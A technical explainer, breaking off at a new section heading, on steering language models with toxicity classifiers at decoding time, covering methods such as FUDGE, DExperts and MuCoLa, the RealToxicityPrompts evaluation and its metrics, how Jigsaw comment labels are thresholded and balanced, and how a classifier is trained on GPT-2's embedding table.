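# Toxicity classifiers as decoding-time constraints on language models: training on shared embeddings and the cost to fluency

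## What does it mean to constrain a language model with a toxicity classifier?

A toxicity classifier is a model that estimates the probability that people would call a piece of text toxic. Websites use such classifiers to moderate comments. Since about 2019, researchers have also used them to steer language models, which write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. The classifier acts only during decoding, the stage when the language model produces text, and the language model's weights stay the same. The constraint is a requirement on the output, such as that its toxicity probability stay below 1%.

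Language models need constraining because they learn from web pages, some of which are abusive. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) estimated in *RealToxicityPrompts* that 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, were toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. They also found that GPT-2 and four other models could produce toxic text from harmless prompts. Further training on clean text helps, but it has to be repeated for every new model. Steering at decoding time avoids this extra training, though it can slow text generation considerably.

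### From a prompt to the next token

Most of the research on this question used GPT-2, which is much smaller than the models of 2026 but shares their basic design. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a teaching tool that runs GPT-2 in a web browser, and one of its example prompts is "Data visualization empowers users to".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Empowers" becomes two tokens, "em" and "powers". An embedding table holds a fixed vector, called a token embedding, for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The model looks up the embedding of each token in the prompt and adds a second vector that marks the token's position.

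These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, where each position takes in information from the positions before it. The result at each position is a hidden state. The token "to" has the same embedding in "users to" and "welcome to", but its hidden states differ because a hidden state reflects all the text so far.

To predict what comes next, the model takes the hidden state at the last position and multiplies it with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. In most modern models, as Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) point out in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, these output vectors come from the same embedding table that the model used at the input. Each multiplication yields one number, the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

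p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the user sets. At a temperature of 1, a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. Lower temperatures increase this ratio. In an example from Cho and colleagues with five candidate tokens, "visualize" has a probability of 73% at a low temperature, "create" 16% and "see" 7%. At a high temperature, their probabilities are 22%, 21% and 20%.

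The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The way it chooses tokens has a large effect on the quality of the text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed that searching for the most probable text leads to endless loops, while drawing from the whole vocabulary leads to gibberish, because the small probabilities of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens add up. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, often 0.9. Most of the toxicity experiments use it.

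### Three places where a classifier can act

The simplest method filters finished text. The model writes a continuation, the classifier scores it, and the program discards it and tries again if the score is too high. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, allowed up to four attempts, stopped at the first with a toxicity probability below 0.01, and otherwise kept the lowest-scoring of the four. Without filtering, 44% of harmless prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25; with filtering, 5% did. For toxic prompts, the figure fell from 87% to 31%. Filtering works less well on these prompts partly because more drafts fail the check. If half of all drafts fail, four independent drafts all fail one time in sixteen, but if nine in ten fail, all four fail about two times in three, and the program has nothing clean to return. Yang and Klein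 (2021), in *FUDGE*, give this inefficiency as a reason to steer the model before the text is finished.

Earlier means at each choice of the next token. Bayes' rule describes the ideal adjustment, which multiplies the language model's probability for a token by the classifier's probability that the text will be non-toxic if that token comes next:

P(token | text so far, non-toxic) ∝ P(token | text so far) × P(non-toxic | text so far + token)^β

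The exponent β is the steering strength. Bayes' rule sets it to 1, and many methods raise it to steer more strongly. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.30 and another 0.20, and the classifier puts the chance of a non-toxic result at 0.2 for the first and 0.9 for the second. With β at 1, the products are 0.06 and 0.18, so the second token becomes three times as likely as the first. With β at 2, it becomes more than thirteen times as likely. This method can require a lot of computation. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) note in *GeDi* that an ordinary classifier has to run once for every candidate token, which with a typical vocabulary means more than 20,000 runs to choose a single token. Yang and Klein reduced this by scoring only the 200 candidates that the language model ranked highest.

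A classifier can also work on a whole draft. Kumar and colleagues filled a fixed number of positions with random token embeddings. They then computed an energy function, a single score that rises when the wording is improbable and when the toxicity probability exceeds the constraint threshold ε. The gradient of that score shows which way to adjust each number in each embedding to lower the energy. Their program moved the embeddings that way, added some noise, replaced each with the nearest real entry in the embedding table, and repeated the cycle up to 250 times. The classifier has to take the language model's own token embeddings as input so that the gradient can reach the draft.

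Revising a draft this way took about 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary left-to-right generation, and the user had to fix the length in advance. But any word can be changed at any point, and the classifier always scores a complete text. Once the draft meets the threshold, the penalty fades and only the language model's probabilities guide further changes. A steering strength β, by contrast, shifts the probabilities at every token, even when the text was unlikely to become toxic.

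### Why half a sentence is hard to judge

People rate the toxicity of complete comments, but a method that steers token by token has to score unfinished text, whose ending may reverse the rating. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". If the next word is "his", he may well take his coat and leave. If it is "her", violence becomes much more likely, but he might also have grabbed her coat to hand it to her. No classifier can determine at the word "her" which ending will follow. At best, it can return the average toxicity of the possible endings, weighted by how common they are. Depending on how strict the setting is, the method then either blocks both the harmless sentence and the violent one at that word or allows both.

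Measurements on real sentences suggest that the problem is common. Gehman and colleagues cut about 100,000 web sentences in two and scored each half separately. The toxicity scores of the two halves were almost uncorrelated (−0.08). Their selection may partly explain this, since they deliberately included many toxic sentences and one toxic half is enough to make a sentence toxic. They also found that some prompts reliably led every model they tested to produce highly toxic text. The innocuous prompts among these tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of".

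A classifier trained only on complete comments is poorly suited to judging unfinished text. One remedy is to train it on the beginnings of comments, each labeled according to the whole comment, so that it learns to predict whether the finished text will be toxic. This improves its predictions on average, but how any one sentence will end remains uncertain.

### The methods that came before

Four steering methods from 2019 to 2021 serve as the usual points of comparison.

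Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced PPLM in *Plug and Play Language Models*. PPLM attaches a small classifier to the language model's hidden states. Before each token, it uses the classifier's gradient to nudge the model's stored activations, typically three to ten times. Gehman and colleagues measured 14 seconds per continuation with PPLM, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

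GeDi uses a smaller language model that can generate toxic or non-toxic text on command. Krause and colleagues compared how likely each candidate token was under the two commands, which let them classify the entire vocabulary with two runs of the small model. Their method generated text more than 30 times faster than PPLM.

In FUDGE, Yang and Klein train a classifier on every prefix of a text to predict a property of the finished text. They then multiply the classifier's output by the language model's probabilities, as in the formula above.

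DExperts, by Liu and colleagues, uses two small language models, one trained on toxic comments and the other on non-toxic ones, rather than a classifier in the strict sense. It subtracts the toxic model's logits from the non-toxic model's, multiplies the difference by a strength of 2, and adds the result to the main model's logits.

### The standard test and its blind spots

Nearly all of these methods have been tested on prompts built by Gehman and colleagues, who took sentences from an open copy of GPT-2's training corpus and scored them with Perspective API, a toxicity scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective's scores have shifted over the years, and the service closes on 31 December 2026. Gehman and colleagues drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, cut them in half and kept the first halves as prompts. The prompts average about 12 tokens, and about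 22,000 of them are toxic on their own. Liu and colleagues later used a random sample of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, and Kumar and colleagues used the same setup, so the two sets of results are comparable.

For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores each one for toxicity. Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5. For the large version of GPT-2 without steering, Liu and colleagues report an average maximum toxicity of 0.527 and a toxicity probability of 0.520.

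Both numbers describe the worst of 25 continuations, so they make the typical output seem more toxic than it is. If all prompts carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.52 would mean that about 3% of single continuations were toxic. The word "maximum" is also misleading, because Welbl and colleagues stress that a Perspective score measures certainty that a text is toxic, not severity. A text scored 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one scored 0.5, but it may be milder. A drop in average maximum toxicity can therefore mean that the remaining insults have become more ambiguous.

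Perspective also makes mistakes, and it makes more of them on generated text than on the forum comments it normally scores. When three of the *RealToxicityPrompts* researchers rated two small samples of 100 texts each by hand, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of GPT-2's texts. Twenty tokens can be too few for anyone to judge, and stopping at the twentieth may cut a word in two. Welbl and colleagues found that leftover fragments such as "ass" could trigger the classifier. When they repeated the test with longer samples and dropped unfinished sentences, the overall results were much the same.

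A model that produced only full stops would pass any toxicity test, so researchers also measure fluency, usually with perplexity as a proxy. A reference model (GPT-2 XL in these experiments) assigns a probability to each token of the continuation, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A perplexity of 25 means that the reference model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 25 equally likely tokens. Unsteered GPT-2 Large scores 25.45 on the standard test.

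Lower perplexity suggests better text only down to a point. Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.38 for human web text and 1.50 for text generated by always choosing the most likely token, but 74% of the generated passages fell into a repetitive loop, compared with 0.3% of the human ones. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) produced the effect deliberately by taking passages from good Wikipedia articles and repeating the last ten tokens twelve times. Average perplexity fell from 412 to under 5, and it fell for nearly every passage. Deleting the final punctuation mark, which barely affects readability, raised the average from 169 to 280.

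They found that perplexities for passages shorter than 25 tokens were scattered mostly between 100 and 1,000, and stabilized only beyond about 100 tokens. This is a particular problem for the toxicity test, where the standard continuations are 20 tokens long. Every method writes to the same length, so a large difference in average perplexity over thousands of prompts is still informative, but a difference of two or three points may not be.

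In a comparison by Kumar and colleagues, FUDGE reached a perplexity of 12.97, half that of unsteered GPT-2. They attribute the low perplexity to repetition and overuse of common words, so they rank methods by how close they stay to the perplexity of unsteered text. This is more sensible than favoring the lowest perplexity, because a constraint is meant to remove toxicity and leave everything else unchanged.

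Papers check for repetition by counting the distinct n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and dividing by the length of the text. For example, "The dog chased the cat" has four different words out of five, so it scores 0.8 for single words. FUDGE scored 0.47 on this measure and unsteered GPT-2 scored 0.58, which fits the explanation of FUDGE's low perplexity. Liu and colleagues compute the figure within the 25 continuations of each prompt, while *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) pools all samples. A larger pool contains more repeats, so figures from the two papers aren't comparable. The measure also ignores meaning, so a string of random words would score close to 1.

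Perplexity penalises nonsense and distinct n-grams penalise repetition, and the two measures are more useful apart than combined. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines them by squaring the score for distinct word pairs and dividing it by the logarithm of perplexity. On the published toxicity results, that formula gives FUDGE about 0.24 and unsteered GPT-2 about 0.22, so FUDGE scores higher even though its text is more repetitive.

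Some papers also report a grammaticality score, which is the share of continuations that a classifier trained on CoLA judges acceptable. CoLA, introduced in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018), is a collection of 10,657 example sentences from linguistics publications, each labelled as acceptable English or not. It fits this task poorly because it contains only complete sentences, while a 20-token continuation starts in the middle of one sentence and often stops in the middle of another. It also leaves out sentences whose only fault is that they describe an odd situation, so a grammatical but absurd continuation can pass. The labels are open to dispute too, since five linguistics students judged 200 of the sentences and their majority view contradicted the label 13% of the time. In the results of Kumar and colleagues, the six systems all scored between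 85% and 92% on grammaticality while their perplexities ranged from 13 to 60, so the score separates them only weakly.

Yang and Klein's results incidentally show how much these proxies depend on the kind of text being scored. They had several systems complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets and scored the original lines in the same way. Shakespeare's lines had a perplexity of 334, against 44 for GPT-2's, and an average grammaticality of 0.29, against 0.52. The evaluation models had learned modern English, so text that departed from it got worse scores. A steering method that pushes a model towards an unusual but good style would score worse for the same reason.

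None of the automatic scores measures whether a continuation follows from its prompt, so researchers still rely on human raters for that. Liu and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of continuations for 120 prompts and asked which was less toxic, more fluent and closer to the topic. Kumar and colleagues ran a similar comparison between their own whole-draft method and DExperts. Raters judged the two methods equal on toxicity and fluency but found the whole-draft method more on topic.

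## What are the classifiers trained on, and who decides what counts as toxic?

The usual training data is the Jigsaw comments dataset, which contains 1,999,514 reader comments on news articles. They come from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. When the plugin shut down in 2017, its owners left the comments in an open archive, according to TensorFlow's page on the dataset. Jigsaw had crowd workers rate the comments and released the ratings in 2019 for a machine-learning contest on Kaggle.

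### How votes become a score

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the rating task. Each worker read a comment and rated it "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic", using Perspective's definition of toxicity.

A comment's score is the fraction of its annotators who chose "toxic" or "very toxic". If seven out of ten choose "toxic", the score is 0.7, and it is still 0.7 if all seven choose "very toxic". The annotators judged each comment without seeing the one it replied to, so they could easily misread a reply that quoted an insult in order to object to it.

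Most toxicity scores are based on only a few ratings. Jigsaw collected up to ten ratings for a typical comment and more for selected ones, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). But *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports a median of four, with 66% of comments having exactly four. With four annotators, a comment can only score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so one changed rating moves its score by 0.25.

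### Where to cut

Most classifiers need a yes-or-no label for each training text, so researchers have to decide which scores count as toxic. The Kaggle contest used a cutoff of 0.5, according to the dataset card for Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*. With that cutoff, about 8% of the comments are labeled toxic.

For DExperts, Liu and colleagues used the same threshold for toxic comments but counted a comment as non-toxic only if no annotator had marked it as toxic. This gave them about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments. They left out the remaining 440,000 or so, more than a fifth of the dataset.

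Kumar and colleagues report the same two totals without stating a rule. A single cut at 0.5 would have given them about 1.84 million non-toxic comments, so they almost certainly dropped the intermediate scores too. *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,401,758 comments with a score of exactly zero, which supports this inference.

Ko and colleagues, who steer a model with a classifier trained on its hidden states, counted a comment as toxic if it received at least one toxic vote. This rule labels 597,754 comments as toxic and raises the toxic share from 8% to 30%.

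Welbl and colleagues made no cut and trained their classifier to predict the fraction itself. Such fractional targets are known as soft labels.

Suppose that two out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, so its score is 0.2. The four rules treat it in four different ways:

| Rule | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments | A comment scoring 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle contest | about 160,000 | about 1.84 million | non-toxic |
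| Liu and colleagues; probably Kumar and colleagues | about 160,000 | about 1.4 million | left out |
| Ko and colleagues | 597,754 | 1,401,758 | toxic |
| Welbl and colleagues | no cut | no cut | target of 0.2 |

For the soft label, the training loss for this comment is

L(p) = −0.2 ln p − 0.8 ln(1 − p)

where p is the classifier's output. The loss is about 0.93 at p = 0.01 and 0.69 at p = 0.5, and it reaches its minimum of 0.50 at p = 0.2. The classifier therefore learns to express the disagreement. Under Ko and colleagues' rule, it learns to push p towards 1, exactly as it would for a comment that all ten annotators found toxic.

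Because few people vote on each comment, all of these labels depend partly on chance. If four annotators rate a comment that 20% of all possible annotators would call toxic, there is a 41% chance that none calls it toxic, a 41% chance that exactly one does and an 18% chance that two or more do. Liu and colleagues' rule would label the comment non-toxic in the first case, leave it unused in the second and label it toxic in the third. Ko and colleagues' rule would label it toxic 59% of the time with four annotators but 89% with ten, so their labels partly reflect how many people rated each comment.

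In principle, soft labels suit a constraint best because they give the threshold a plain meaning. A limit of 0.01 allows only text that fewer than one person in a hundred would call toxic. Leaving out disputed comments gives cleaner labels, but the classifier then isn't trained on the borderline text that the threshold has to sort. Published results can't show how much this matters for steering, because the teams used different steering methods as well as different labels.

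### Whose votes count

Some disagreement would remain no matter how many people voted. Welbl and colleagues had at least three annotators rate each of their language model's continuations, choosing from nearly the same four answers that Jigsaw offered. Agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Only about 1% of the answers were "not sure", so the annotators who disagreed mostly held firm opinions.

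*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a survey of 17,280 people, found some disagreement about 85% of the comments it covered. In the Jigsaw data, by contrast, 70% of comments have no toxic votes, so at most 30% can have a split vote. Survey respondents had more ways to differ because they rated comments on a finer scale, from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic", and also said whether they were comfortable seeing each comment on any platform. Jigsaw's two-way score hides some of these differences, and a panel of four will often miss a minority view.

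Raters from different groups also disagree about what is toxic. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) gave the same comments to three pools of raters in the United States: people who identified as African American, people who identified as LGBTQ, and people who identified as neither. The pools differed significantly in how they rated comments about identity.

A toxicity score of 0.2 can describe either a comment that all annotators find slightly questionable or one that a fifth of them find clearly insulting and the rest find harmless. A threshold of 0.5 labels both comments non-toxic, so the makeup of the rater pool determines whose objections affect the classifier.

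### What balancing does to the probabilities

In the data that Liu and colleagues selected, non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost nine to one. A classifier could be right about 90% of the time by always answering "non-toxic". To prevent this, Kumar and colleagues trained on the 160,000 toxic comments and a random sample of 160,000 non-toxic ones.

Balancing changes what the output means. If the classifier is well calibrated, an output of 0.5 marks a text that would be equally at home among the toxic and the non-toxic comments. In the original mix, only about one such text in ten would be toxic. The conversion is

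p / (1 − p) = r × q / (1 − q)

where q is the balanced classifier's output, p is the probability in the original mix, and r is the ratio of toxic to non-toxic comments in that mix, here about 0.114.

Kumar and colleagues required a toxicity probability below 0.01. By this formula, that corresponds to about 0.0012 in the original mix. A text with a 5% chance of being toxic would score 0.32 and fail. Welbl and colleagues also set their filter at 0.01, but they trained their classifier on soft labels and mention no balancing, so Kumar and colleagues' threshold is probably much stricter.

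Balancing the training data also strengthens methods that steer token by token. Suppose one candidate token leads to toxic text 1% of the time and another 10% of the time. With a classifier trained on unbalanced data, the probabilities of a non-toxic result are 0.99 and 0.90, so steering favors the first token by a ratio of only 1.1. Training on balanced data changes these probabilities to about 0.92 and 0.51, which raises the ratio to 1.8. The same steering strength β has a different effect in each case, so β values aren't comparable between classifiers trained on different mixes.

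Ko and colleagues balanced the two classes without sampling. They kept all their comments and placed the boundary midway between the average toxic and the average non-toxic comment, which treats the classes as equally common. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), which studies whether toxicity probabilities can be trusted, uses a sample of 200,000 comments that keeps the natural 8% share of toxic comments.

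None of this necessarily makes a classifier worse at ranking texts from least to most toxic. Users can undo the effect of balancing by choosing a different threshold if they know the training mix.

### From comments to continuations

Welbl and colleagues report 96.8% accuracy and Kumar and colleagues about 93%, but both figures need to be compared with a baseline. If Welbl and colleagues' validation comments had the usual 8% toxic share, a classifier that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 92%. On a balanced test it would score 50%, so Kumar and colleagues' classifier may be the better one despite its lower accuracy. But their test was probably also easier, because it would have left out the comments that people disagree about.

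Neither figure measures how often the classifier is right when it flags a continuation, because that depends on how rare toxic text is. Suppose a classifier is right 93% of the time on both toxic and non-toxic text, and 3% of continuations are toxic, which is roughly the rate for unsteered GPT-2. Out of 1,000 continuations, it would flag 28 of the 30 toxic ones and 68 of the 970 non-toxic ones, so about seven in ten flagged continuations would be non-toxic.

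Welbl and colleagues saw the same effect in Perspective's scores. After they applied strong measures against toxicity, Perspective still scored some continuations as likely to be toxic, but human raters judged most of these harmless.

The texts also differ. The training comments are complete contributions to arguments between news readers, and some of the cues that help classify them will be missing from a 20-token fragment of machine-written text. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective tended to agree with human raters more often on longer continuations.

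An experiment on sentiment shows that a classifier's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how well it steers a language model. Kumar and colleagues trained one classifier on about 4,000 movie reviews per class and another on about 280,000 Yelp reviews per class, then used each to steer GPT-2 towards positive text. The Yelp classifier was more accurate on its own test set, at 98% compared with 92%. Yet an independent classifier trained on 15 datasets rated 83% of the 20-token outputs steered by the Yelp classifier as positive, compared with 88% for the movie classifier. The outputs steered by the movie classifier were also rated positive more often by a classifier trained on movie reviews (85%) than by one trained on Yelp reviews (78%).

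The last result is a reason for caution about the toxicity experiments, because their training data and Perspective, which scores their outputs, have a common origin. Jigsaw runs Perspective, and its annotators rated the Civil Comments under Perspective's published guidelines. A classifier trained on those ratings has learned something close to Perspective's standard for toxicity, including any gaps that come from the guidelines. Perspective's scores may therefore overstate the reduction in toxicity that a reader would notice.

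### ToxiGen and implicit hate

Toxicity is also more common in comments about certain subjects. In Borkan and colleagues' figures, 28% of the comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A classifier can learn to treat the subject itself as a sign of toxicity and so flag harmless mentions of it. It can also miss hostile statements that contain no insults or swearing.

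Hartvigsen and colleagues released ToxiGen in 2022 to address both problems. They used GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, to write around 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups, roughly half of them toxic and the rest harmless. Nearly all the toxic ones are implicit, meaning they express contempt without slurs or profanity.

For some of its statements, ToxiGen raised the probability of tokens that would lead a toxicity classifier to the wrong answer as GPT-3 generated the text. This produced hateful statements that the classifier labeled harmless and harmless ones that it labeled hateful, which are the most useful examples for training it.

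Annotators checked a subset of ToxiGen's machine-written statements and judged 94.5% of the toxic ones to be hate speech. Further training on ToxiGen improved existing classifiers on three datasets of human-written text. This suggests that classifiers can learn something about human hostility from machine-written examples that they do not learn from ordinary comments.

The labels are the weak point, because Hartvigsen and colleagues gave each statement the label of the examples in its prompt, assuming that the generated text would be hateful or harmless to match. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which re-annotates ToxiGen and four other datasets, describes ToxiGen's toxicity labels as particularly noisy for this reason. The 94.5% agreement doesn't rule this out, since it covers only a checked subset and doesn't measure whether the statements GPT-3 was supposed to make harmless were in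 fact harmless.

ToxiGen's short, machine-written statements resemble a steered model's output more closely than news comments do. But none of the four steering experiments compared above used ToxiGen for training, and it is unclear how much it would improve them.

### Attempts to correct the labels

TRuST, the re-annotated collection, contains nearly 300,000 examples labeled for toxicity, the group targeted and the toxic words. People labeled just over 10,000 of them. The TRuST team tested several models on that portion and used the best ones to label the rest, so most of the new labels are classifier outputs. The new labels offer consistency across five sources, but models trained on them will learn any systematic errors the labeling models made.

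Other corrections deal with the missing context. In one subset of 9,969 Civil Comments, each comment has new ratings from five people who saw the comment it replied to. *"You" Is Not Toxic*, from October 2026, extends the idea to whole reply threads by having two language models, Haiku and Qwen, label every comment with and without the preceding one. Comparing the two labels shows where context changes how a model labels a comment, but not whether people would agree.

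The original votes remain in use. A simple way to make them more reliable is to ignore comments with few annotators. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) requires at least five, which would discard at least two-thirds of the comments if applied to the whole dataset.

That may be an acceptable trade-off. When Liu and colleagues trained their two steering models on only about 650 comments each, they still reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi, the strongest earlier method in their comparison. More data improved the results further, but a few thousand carefully rated comments could be enough to test whether better labels make better constraints.

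## How can a classifier read the language model's own token embeddings?

MuCoLa, a method by Kumar and colleagues, revises a whole draft by adjusting the draft's token embeddings. It therefore needs the gradient of the toxicity classifier's output with respect to those embeddings.

MuCoLa gets this gradient by training the classifier on the language model's embedding table. Both models then take the same vectors as input, so the program can add their gradients together. An ordinary classifier has its own embedding table, and its gradient applies only to its own vectors. The gradient can't be taken with respect to the tokens themselves either, because it describes the effect of very small changes, and a position in a text can hold "idiot" or "friend" but nothing in between.

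An earlier method, from *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (Kumar, Malmi and colleagues, 2021), needed a shared vocabulary but not a shared embedding table. It stored a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position of the draft. To score the draft, the program picked the most probable token at each position and looked up its embedding in each model's own table. It then applied the gradient to the probabilities as if it had skipped the picking step. Storing all these probabilities makes the draft much larger. With GPT2-Large, each position takes 50,257 numbers instead of the 1,280 in a token embedding, so a 20-token draft grows from 25,600 numbers to about a million.

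### Converting an existing classifier

Kumar and colleagues started from RoBERTa-base, a model of about 125 million parameters that Facebook researchers released in 2019. RoBERTa suits classification because it processes a whole text at once and doesn't generate text. They replaced its embedding table with the one from GPT2-Large, the language model they wanted to steer.

The new vectors were too long, because RoBERTa-base's layers expect 768 numbers per token. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a linear projection, a matrix W with 768 rows and 1,280 columns:

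u = W e

Here e is GPT2-Large's embedding of a token, and u is the shorter vector that goes into RoBERTa's layers.

They then fine-tuned the model on the balanced set of 320,000 Jigsaw comments, updating W and RoBERTa's layers but keeping GPT2-Large's embedding table frozen. Training ran for three epochs, or passes through the data, with a learning rate of 1e-5 and an effective batch size of 64, for a total of about 15,000 updates. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) reports 94% accuracy for a classifier built the same way, close to the 93% that Kumar and colleagues reached, so the result seems easy to reproduce.

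The embedding table has to stay frozen while the classifier trains. Otherwise the classifier would end up with its own version of the table, which would no longer match the vectors in a draft. Freezing probably also helps with words that are rare in the comments. If a rare insult has an embedding close to those of common insults, W maps it to a nearby point even if the classifier never saw it during training.

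When the classifier's gradient travels back to the draft, it passes through W in reverse:

∇ₑ f = Wᵀ ∇ᵤ f

where f is the classifier's score. Because W turns 1,280 numbers into 768, there are at least 512 independent directions in which a draft vector can move without changing the classifier's output at all. Along those directions, only the language model affects the draft. The classifier also can't tell apart two tokens whose embeddings differ only in those directions, though training gives W a reason to preserve whatever distinguishes toxic words from harmless ones.

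### When vocabularies and tables don't match

Changing the embedding table also means changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens and assigns each token a number. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) followed the same method in *BOLT*. They trained their classifiers with GPT2-Large's tokenizer because RoBERTa's vocabulary doesn't match GPT2-Large's.

The two vocabularies differ mainly in how they number their tokens. RoBERTa uses GPT-2's rules for splitting text, so both models divide ordinary English into the same pieces. But the token for "the" with a space in front is number 262 in GPT-2's vocabulary and number 5 in RoBERTa's, and RoBERTa has a few extra special tokens. Combining RoBERTa's tokenizer with GPT-2's embedding table would therefore give nearly every word the wrong vector. Using GPT-2's tokenizer avoids this problem. RoBERTa's layers still receive text split as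 it was in their training, and W only has to translate the vectors.

A classifier is harder to connect to the language model if its tokenizer splits words differently. *Spinning Language Models* (2021), a paper about planting hidden biases in text generators, describes two ways to do it. When one generator token corresponds to two classifier tokens, a mapping matrix can weight each by 0.5, which gives the classifier the average of their embeddings. Alternatively, the program can use only the first of the two tokens. Both methods lose information. If the classifier splits "unkind" into "un" and "kind", the average doesn't show which part came first, and "un" alone leaves out "kind", the more important part. The mapping matrix also works on probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which MuCoLa was meant to avoid.

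A more recent method, *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), works without the classifier's gradient. It makes small changes to the input embeddings, measures how the toxicity score of the model's completions changes, and uses the differences to estimate the gradient. Because the method needs only the score, the scoring model can use any tokenizer and embeddings, but each estimate requires several extra runs of the language model.

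MuCoLa also relies on GPT-2 using the same embedding table for input and output, because each vector in a draft is both context for later tokens and the token to predict at its own position. Kumar and colleagues say that for language models with separate tables, the draft can consist of vectors from the output table without significant loss in performance. The classifier, too, would then have to learn from the output table.

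Each language model needs its own classifier of this kind, even within one model family. GPT-2 XL has the same tokenizer as GPT-2 Large, but its embeddings have 1,600 dimensions, so W would have the wrong shape. Training a new classifier with 125 million parameters is a fairly small job, though.

### The energy function and its multiplier

MuCoLa's energy function has one term for the language model and one for the constraint that the toxicity probability p stay below the threshold ε, which is 0.01 in the toxicity experiments:

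E(draft) = −log P(draft | prompt) + λ (f(draft) − c)

The first term is low when the language model assigns the draft a high probability. In the second term, f measures the draft's toxicity, c is the highest value the threshold allows, and λ is a multiplier that sets how much a violation counts. The whole expression is called a Lagrangian.

Replacing λ with a fixed weight would be simpler, but a good weight is hard to choose because log-probabilities and classifier scores are on different scales. In a translation example from Kumar, Malmi and colleagues, every fixed weighting they tried improved only one of the two objectives. A fixed weight would also keep pushing after the text has become harmless, as a steering strength β does.

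MuCoLa adjusts λ as it goes. The multiplier starts at 0, and every 20 iterations the program updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (f − c))

with a step size α of 1.0. While the draft violates the constraint, f − c is positive and λ grows. Once the draft satisfies the constraint, λ shrinks towards 0.

Kumar and colleagues apply the constraint to the logarithm of the probability, so f = ln p. For a draft with a toxicity probability of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.01, f = ln 0.30 = −1.20 and c = ln 0.01 = −4.61. The difference is 3.40, so λ rises from 0 to 3.40. If the draft's probability has dropped to 0.05 by the next update, the difference is ln 5 = 1.61 and λ rises to 5.01. If the probability then reaches 0.005, the difference is −0.69, so λ falls by 0.69 at each update and would take eight updates, or 160 iterations, to return to 0.

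That is a large part of the 250 iterations available, and meanwhile the penalty keeps pushing a draft that is already acceptable. To reduce this problem, Kumar and colleagues use a damped version, which adds the current difference to λ whenever the program computes the penalty. With λ at 5.01, the penalty's weight is 6.62 when the draft scores 0.05 and drops to 4.32 as soon as the score falls to 0.005, before the next update of λ.

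The same limit can also be written as a requirement that the probability of the text being non-toxic exceed 0.99. Then f is −ln(1 − p), and the first update raises λ only to 0.35. Both versions accept the same texts, but they differ in how strongly they change the draft. The table shows how strongly each measure responds to a small change in the classifier's raw score, which a final step converts to p.

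| Measure f | First value of λ (p = 0.30) | Response at p = 0.99 | Response at p = 0.30 | Response at p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| ln p | 3.40 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| −ln(1 − p) | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Without a logarithm, the pull almost vanishes both for very toxic drafts and for drafts just above the threshold, which explains why Kumar and colleagues say that the logarithm gives a better gradient. With ln p, the pull is strong near the threshold and weak for drafts that the classifier scores as certainly toxic, while −ln(1 − p) reverses this pattern. Their description fits either version. Kumar, Malmi and colleagues used the probability of the desired label in a similar constraint on formality, which would correspond to the last row. Anyone who reimplements the method should check which version is used, because after the first update at p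 = 0.30 the undamped pull is more than 20 times as strong with ln p.

### Following the gradient with added noise

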